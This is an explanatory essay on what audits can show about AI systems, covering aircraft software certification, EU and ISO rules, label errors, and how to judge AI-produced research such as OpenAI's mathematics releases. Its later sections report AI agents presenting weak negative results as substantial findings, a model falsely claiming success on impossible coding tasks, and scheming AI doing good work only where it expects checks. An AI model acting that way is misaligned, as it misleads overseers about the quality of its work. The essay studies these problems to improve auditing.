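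Certifiers therefore rely on how the software was developed. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers of the most critical programs must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with an independent check. They must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test of that code, and the tests must exercise every condition in every decision the program makes. Certifiers take compliance as evidence that serious design errors would probably have been found before the aircraft flew.

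They do not take it as evidence for a particular failure rate. The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development records. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Experiments can't provide the evidence either. To show that a development method reliably produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours, researchers would have to test many programs built that way for hundreds of thousands of years each. Butler and Finelli note that experiments can expose a bad method but can't prove that any method is good enough. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only relatively modest reliability claims can be scientifically justified.

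### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Evidence about how a system was developed is probably weaker for AI than for aircraft software. An engineer can write down exactly when an autopilot must disengage, and a reviewer can find the lines of code that make it do so. Nobody can specify that precisely what a fracture looks like in an image, and no particular lines of code in a neural network recognise one. The company can document how it chose its images and trained the network, but nobody can use these records to trace a requirement to the behaviour that meets it.

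But many claims about AI systems are modest enough to test. If a detector missed none of 300 randomly chosen fractures, the rule of three would support the claim that it misses fewer than 1%. Software can also run faster in a test than in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system to their standard would take more than a million years if it receives ten inputs a second, but about 16 months if it receives one input a day and can process each test input in a tenth of a second. They add that testers must check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

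An auditor should therefore ask how rare the errors need to be. A hospital can measure whether a detector misses 5% of fractures or 10%. But if a company claims that its model will help with a disastrous cyberattack less than once in a billion conversations, its evidence will be mostly about process, as it is for the aircraft engineers.

### What each kind of evidence supports

AI audits can examine documents, management processes, test methods or measured behaviour. For the fracture detector, these might support the following conclusions:

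| What the auditor examines | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A plan to test every update before release | The company has made a commitment that others can hold it to |
| Management process | Dated records of the tests and of who approved each release | The company followed its rules |
| Test methods | The share of deliberately planted faults that the tests catch | Errors of those kinds would probably have been noticed |
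| Measured behaviour | Mistakes on a random sample of images with confirmed diagnoses | Errors are rare on images like those in the sample |

An auditor needs to know both the share of faults that a company's tests detect and the number they found, because a high detection rate alone does not show that faults are rare. Suppose the auditor plants 50 faults in a copy of the system, and the company's tests find 40 of them. The same tests found 20 real faults in the latest version, and the company fixed them. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 25, so about five remain. If the tests had found no real faults, the same 80% detection rate would suggest that few or none remain.

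Even then, she has estimated how many faults remain, not how often the system fails. In the program that Butler and Finelli discuss, one repair cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 11%, while a later one cut it only from 0.12% to 0.08%. So five remaining faults could affect one image in ten or one in a million.

Failed checks often support firmer conclusions than passed ones. If the company can't say which images it used for testing, its published accuracy has no support. If the records show that staff skipped the tests before three updates, the company broke its own rule, and a hospital has reason to distrust its other assurances. But neither missing nor complete records show whether the detector is accurate.

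### What laws and standards ask for

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 17 will require providers of those systems to have a documented quality-management system. It must cover design control, testing before, during and after development, data management, incident reporting and who is responsible for what. An auditor can check all of this without knowing whether any of the AI's outputs are correct. She can also ask whether the tests are any good, but the article sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

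Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their instructions to state how accurate they are, but it sets no general minimum. Providers assess their own compliance for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. A declaration of conformity therefore doesn't show that an outside auditor has checked a system's error rates.

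ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, also concerns management. An organisation can obtain a certificate by showing that it has an AI policy, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The standard sets no limit on a product's error rate. In principle, a company whose detector misses a fifth of fractures could keep its certificate if it had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures for dealing with it. The certificate is evidence that the company follows a recognised set of rules. This may be useful, since a company that records complaints, for example, can at least learn from them.

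Three American measures concern the auditors more than the tests. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes an external auditor but is voluntary. None of these provisions determines what kind of evidence an audit will produce. An independent auditor who checks each year whether a company has followed its own safety plan can conclude that the company has done so. To conclude that dangerous behaviour is rare, the auditor would have to test the model, and even testing wouldn't be enough if the behaviour were very rare.

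### Five accurate tools that disappointed a hospital

Measured behaviour is the strongest of these kinds of evidence, but it still depends on the labels that serve as correct answers. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed managers at a large American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. Each tool had high published accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the managers tried them in practice.

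The managers looked for an explanation and began to question the labels, which presented experts' conclusions as facts even though many were uncertain. Experts deal with such uncertainty through practices that the tools had not learned. For example, a radiologist who is unsure about a faint line might compare it with an older image or find out where the patient feels pain. Once the managers understood this difference, they could better judge what each tool was good for.

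A simple calculation shows how much label errors can matter. Suppose a detector agrees with 95% of the labels, but only 90% of them are right. If it disagrees only with wrong labels, it is right 95% of the time. If it disagrees only with right labels, it repeats every wrong one and is right just 85% of the time. The published figure would be 95% in both cases.

Here evidence about procedure can help an auditor judge a measurement. Without reading an X-ray herself, she can ask who labelled the images, whether they worked separately, how often they disagreed and whether anyone later confirmed the diagnoses. If one tired doctor labelled every image from a single view, she should trust the published accuracy less, although she still won't know whether it is too high or too low. The hospital's trials suggest also letting doctors test the tool on their own cases before the hospital buys it.

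### Who audits, and what may she see?

An audit is also a procedure that produces claims, and the hospital usually can't check those claims directly. But it can judge the audit by procedural criteria, such as whether the auditor was independent and what she had access to.

The case for independent auditors rests partly on incentives. PCAST wanted a disinterested third party to oversee the tests that forensic examiners take, and quoted the president of the leading American testing firm as saying that "easy tests are favored by the community". An AI company that chooses and pays its auditor has the same reason to prefer a lenient one. An auditor who fears losing the client may pass unsound detectors nearly as often as sound ones, and a hospital would then learn as little from the auditor's approval as from that of radiologists who have only watched a demonstration.

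Independent auditors can lack expertise, which was the prosecutors' complaint about PCAST. Someone who has never worked for an AI company may not know where to look for faults, and the people who do know may hope to work for the company again. An audit team can include both, as long as the company doesn't choose the members or approve their findings.

Even a perfectly independent auditor can conclude only as much as her access allows. If she sees only documents, she can't show that errors are rare. If the company chooses the images she tests, it may leave out the difficult ones. Suppose a detector is wrong on 30% of the hardest tenth of images and on 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 3.9%, but an auditor who never sees the hard images will measure 1%. She should be able to draw her own sample from the images on which hospitals use the detector. To check whether the company followed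 its rules, she also needs the original logs, because a summary may leave out releases that nobody tested. Her report should state what she asked for and didn't get.

Independence and access make it possible for an auditor to find faults, but they don't show that she does. We can find out by giving auditors systems with planted faults and counting how many they catch. The auditors shouldn't know which systems contain the planted faults, since they might search harder in a test than they do for a paying client. A hospital would learn much more from a registry like California's if the registry published these results alongside auditors' names.

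## How should an AI researcher be judged when most of its results cannot be checked?

A hospital can test an auditor with planted faults because whoever planted them knows where they are, but nobody knows in advance which of a researcher's new findings are wrong. People usually wait for a human researcher's colleagues to repeat the work, build on it or quietly stop using it. AI systems can now produce findings faster than colleagues can respond in these ways, so a laboratory or a government may have to decide whether to rely on a thousand findings after checking a few dozen.

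How hard it is to judge an AI researcher depends on the field. Mathematics has the strictest check, and in October 2026 OpenAI published enough AI-written mathematics to show what that check covers and what happens without it.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

On 6 October, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing results from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives the main figures. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Each result took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

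*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results, roughly 156, come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

Lean can check with near certainty whether the theorem as stated follows from the accepted axioms, so a reader doesn't need to know who wrote the proof or how many critics saw it. But somebody has to translate the problem into Lean first, and the translation can go wrong. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard statement into an easy one. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

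A published paper can also differ from its computer-checked proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the paper with the computer-checked proof, written in Lean, and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who reads the paper is studying an argument that no computer has checked.

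Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The theorems may all be true, but an auditor assessing the model's research ability would give it less credit for those two.

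### The proofs that people have to read

The other 216 or so results depend on expert readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first failure, a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others relied. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 other manuscripts. The three came from a group of papers without Lean proofs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only errors that somebody found in a day.

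Reports differ on who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. If outsiders found it, the release worked as a venue for criticism, as Longino's first norm requires. If OpenAI's staff found it, an auditor should ask why they hadn't examined the manuscripts before publication and how many they have examined since.

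The results with Lean proofs provide little evidence about the others. If OpenAI tried to formalise every proof, a wrong proof could have succeeded only if it was translated into Lean incorrectly, so nearly all the errors would be among the 216 results without a Lean proof. If a tenth of the 372 results were wrong, and all 37 of those were in this group, its error rate would be 17%.

The machine checks may also be missing from the papers a particular reader needs to check. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory and found seven of them relevant and only one with a Lean proof. Some papers are also hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who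 found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Readers who can't follow a paper's argument will struggle to criticise it, even though the paper is public.

Readers would also learn a lot from the model's failures. In the prompt Mowshowitz quotes, the model was instructed that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". This doesn't encourage a model to report that it is stuck. Suppose it wrote a purported proof for nearly every problem, and about 3,600 of these were wrong. A filter that rejected 99% of the wrong proofs would still let 36 through, about a tenth of the 372 published results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. If OpenAI also published the failed attempts,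 outsiders could estimate how often the model presents a wrong proof instead of reporting that it has none.

Longino's third norm, public standards, is easier for an auditor to check here. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that an independent advisory group had recommended disclosing the prompts and computing costs. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

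Experts can check most proofs if they take the time, so OpenAI could pay them to referee 60 of the 216 results, chosen at random. If they found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the share of the 216 with serious errors below about 5%. But this works only if the referees can see the proofs. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the committee publishes the proof, other people can judge the claim only by what they know of OpenAI and the committee.

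### Code that works and papers that don't

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean, but some results can be scored. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by Wen and others in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. The agents reportedly did better than the humans in a limited comparison.

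A common score for this kind of training is the share of the performance gap that it closes. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of the test questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 90% correctly if it had trained on the right answers. If the strong model reaches 80% by training on the weak model's answers, it has closed 20 of the 30 points, or two-thirds of the gap. Researchers can calculate this because they have the right answers to the test questions. But such training is meant to prepare for cases where nobody has them, such as people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do, and the score can't show that a method will work there.

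Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same question, so they could judge the answers better than most reviewers.

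The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets. They then presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. Both runs ended with more than half the credit unspent.

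The most useful result for an auditor is that the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and carrying on in the same direction. They had instructions to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision and raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. To notice this, an auditor would have had to check whether the research design had changed, because a count of reviews and revisions would have made the agents look unusually responsive.

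Two papers are far too few to give an error rate. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own ways of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was probably not specific to one model. They plan to test newer models. Their result is still a reason not to treat working code as evidence of sound research.

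### Judging the work and judging its source

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how the work was produced. For example, someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate could try to follow its claims, or could ask about the authors' reputation and the peer review.

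People usually judge a claim by both its content and its source. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that Bob could invent such a story. If 90% of true alibis and 10% of false ones are this consistent, the story multiplies the odds that Bob is honest by nine. But if Bob were a superintelligence who could make any lie equally consistent, the story would not change the odds. Similarly, a well-argued research paper used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had thought about the subject for months, but it is weaker evidence now that an AI system can write one in an afternoon.

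Process-focused evaluation includes experiments on the system that does the work, as well as Longino's norms. Carlsmith's main question is how an AI system generalises, meaning whether it keeps doing good work when it moves from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. He suggests studying this on tasks of increasing difficulty. Suppose people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 only and test it on level 2. The result is some evidence of how well a model trained on levels 1 and 2 will do on level 3.

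The strength of this evidence depends on what changes between the levels. Suppose the model gets 5% of level 1 problems wrong and 10% of level 2 problems. If each level adds five percentage points, it will get 15% wrong at level 3. If the error rate doubles each time, it will get 20% wrong. Both patterns fit the data, and both could be wrong if level 3 needs a skill that the easier problems didn't test. Data from more levels would help to choose between the patterns, but some uncertainty about the last step would remain.

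Carlsmith is mainly concerned with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. He divides research into three kinds. In some fields, researchers mostly try to improve a number. In what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they can test ideas against experiments or formal proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, they mostly have to rely on thinking questions through. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two, because people have a good record of evaluating them, and he wants to use the automated researchers to develop better ways of evaluating the third.

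Carlsmith points out an important exception to his proposal. An AI system that is scheming, or hiding its real aims, could do good work where it expects to be checked and poor work elsewhere. Its record on checkable tasks would then not show how well it does the others. He therefore also wants tools for examining what goes on inside a model, so that people don't have to rely only on its behaviour.

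### Why the remaining errors may be hard to see

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could mislead people even if no AI system is scheming. Their concern is hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People are good at some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a picture, even though nobody can fully specify what a bus looks like. They may well be bad at others, such as deciding whether an experiment on a small model provides any evidence about a much more capable one.

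They first argue that training a model for human approval concentrates its errors where reviewers miss them. Suppose a model's reports contain 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes errors in the same proportions, because it can only penalise what reviewers notice, the next set of reports will contain 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones.

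| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the reports | 200 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 100 | 18 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 100 | 82 |

The reviewers will see an improvement of 82%, although the number of errors they miss has fallen by only 18%. This weakens Longino's first norm, because critics can have every opportunity to object and still miss the errors. To answer the argument, a laboratory would have to measure what share of the errors in the trained model's work its reviewers catch. Their catch rate on human papers, or on the model's work before training, would overestimate this share.

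Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. For example, an AI researcher testing whether another model schemes might name the file `scheming_test.py`, from which the model could infer that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. This mainly weakens the norm of public standards, because people write standards with familiar mistakes in mind, and a paper can meet them all and still contain an unfamiliar one. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would provide some evidence about which errors reviewers miss. One team prompts an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers, another team tries to find them with AI help, and the researchers record which kinds go undetected. But errors that an AI hides on request may differ from those it makes by accident.

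The third argument concerns the evidence as a whole, because AI researchers with the same weights and training data may share assumptions, just as different language models often give the same wrong answers. Suppose ten papers conclude that a new system is safe, and each had a 20% chance of reaching that conclusion if the system were unsafe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would call an unsafe system safe is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that they all rest on the same false assumption, one that would lead them all to call the system safe, the chance is at least one in twenty.

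This correlation weakens tempered equality, because ten papers by copies of one model contribute only one perspective. Answering the objection would require evidence that doesn't depend on the shared assumption, or a record of how often such papers have been wrong together on questions with known answers.

An AI system may also produce arguments that no human can follow. This would weaken the uptake of criticism, since nobody could tell whether a reply had answered an objection. People could still ask the system for predictions they can test, as they would with a theory they only half understand.

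Human researchers make undetected errors too. One example from Bowkis and colleagues is the luminiferous ether, which most 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has usually corrected such mistakes over time, but they worry that in alignment research, people may discover a mistake only after relying on it to deploy a dangerous system.

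Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith mostly about how much alignment research resembles normal science. Carlsmith thinks a lot of it can draw on experiments. Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers can run the experiments, but argue that someone must still judge what the results imply for a system that nobody can safely test. They also point out that people can't directly measure how well a model generalises to a task if they can't evaluate its work on that task. This is a good objection to relying on a single easier task, but a weaker one to relying on a series of tasks whose answers the researchers know and the model doesn't.

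The paper gives reasons to expect hidden errors but doesn't measure how common they are. The faults it cites in current models are mostly easy to catch. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks, and an evaluator can recognise those claims as false because the tasks have no solution. Whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research is still an open question.

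### An illustrative audit of 1,000 findings

An auditor who accepts these arguments still has to assess the findings. In a hypothetical case, an AI researcher has produced 1,000 findings. The auditor can check 200 of them against experiments or proofs, but nobody can yet check the other 800. She checks a random sample of 60 from the 200 and finds 3 wrong, an error rate of 5% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%.

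If the 5% is exact, 10 of the 200 checkable findings are wrong. The overall error rate is then 10/1,000, or 1%, if all the other 800 are right, and 810/1,000, or 81%, if they are all wrong. She can't narrow this range without some assumption about the 800. Even checking all 200 findings would not help much, because the range would still be 80 percentage points wide, equal to the percentage of findings she can't check.

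To do better, she has to assume something about how the two groups compare. If the other 800 findings are at most m times as error-prone as the checkable ones, then

overall error rate ≤ 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × m × 5%

| The other 800 findings are at most | Overall error rate is at most |
|---|---|
| as error-prone as the checkable ones | 5% |
| twice as error-prone | 9% |
| three times as error-prone | 13% |
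| ten times as error-prone | 41% |
| twenty times as error-prone | 81% |

A company that reports an error rate of 5% for all 1,000 findings is assuming that m is 1. A more cautious auditor might assume that m is at most 3 and report a limit of 13%. But her sample is small, and if the true rate among the checkable findings is 14%, the top of her interval, the same assumption gives a limit of about 36%. Checking all 200 checkable findings would remove the uncertainty from sampling, so it is worth doing once she has good evidence for m.

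The choice of m matters more than anything she has measured, and she can't estimate it from the 60 checks. In the mathematics release, a multiplier would not make sense. If every result with a Lean proof is right, the error rate among those results is zero, and so is any multiple of it. An auditor would need to estimate the error rate of the other results directly.

### What could support "three times"?

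The company could offer procedural evidence that all 1,000 findings came from the same system and went through the same review, and that nobody knew beforehand which ones the auditor would check. This would rule out some reasons for a large difference, such as extra care with the findings that were likely to be checked. It would not show that the review works equally well in both groups. If reviewers remove 90% of errors when they can run an experiment and 20% when they can only read the argument, and both groups started with the same error rate, the 800 would end up with eight times the error rate of the 200. The auditor needs tests that measure the difference.

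She could start by giving the AI researcher questions whose answers she has and it doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after the model's training data ends. They also suggest tasks that a specialist can judge easily but other people can't, so that non-specialist reviewers face the same difficulty as they would with the 800. Kirgis and colleagues used a version of this test with their unpublished papers.

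In February 2026, mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems that they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct. OpenAI had been confident in another attempt, but experts judged it wrong. Without their feedback, people might have accepted that proof.

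In the invented audit, "three times" means an error rate of at most 15% among the 800. If the auditor mixed 60 questions with known answers into the researcher's ordinary work and it got 3 wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate would extend to about 14%, which is just low enough. With 4 wrong, the interval would extend to about 16%, which is too high. The auditor would also have to argue that the 60 questions resemble the 800. The 60 come from research that somebody managed to complete, so they may be easier than the questions people most want answered. An AI researcher might also treat the test questions differently if it recognised them, as some firearms examiners seem to do.

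Uncheckable findings can also become checkable with time. Suppose that after two years the auditor can check 100 of the 800, and 12 are wrong. That error rate is 2.4 times the rate among the original 200, which fits her assumption. Without any assumption about the remaining 700, the possible error rate across all 1,000 findings narrows from between 1% and 81% to between 2.2% and 72.2%. She should have a copy of all 1,000 findings from the start so that the company cannot later leave out its failures. However, the findings that become checkable first may be the easiest ones, and waiting does little for someone who must decide now whether to deploy a system.

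Instead of waiting, companies can estimate m from an earlier model's findings, some of which people have since checked. But that estimate is for a different model. If the newer model has had more training for human approval, its errors may be harder to find, and the old multiplier could be too low.

The auditor could instead ask another team to answer some of the 800 questions without seeing the first answers. Sutherland wants something similar in mathematics. OpenAI says that nearly all its results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Repeating the run would test OpenAI's account of how the model found a proof, but it would not be a good test of the proof itself because the same model might repeat a mistake.

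A team with different methods provides a better test. But if the team and the AI researcher make the same mistakes, they will agree more often without either being more accurate, like the two fracture detectors trained on the same badly labelled images. So the auditor can't treat a low rate of disagreement as support for "three times" until she knows how often that happens, and she can learn that only from questions with known answers.
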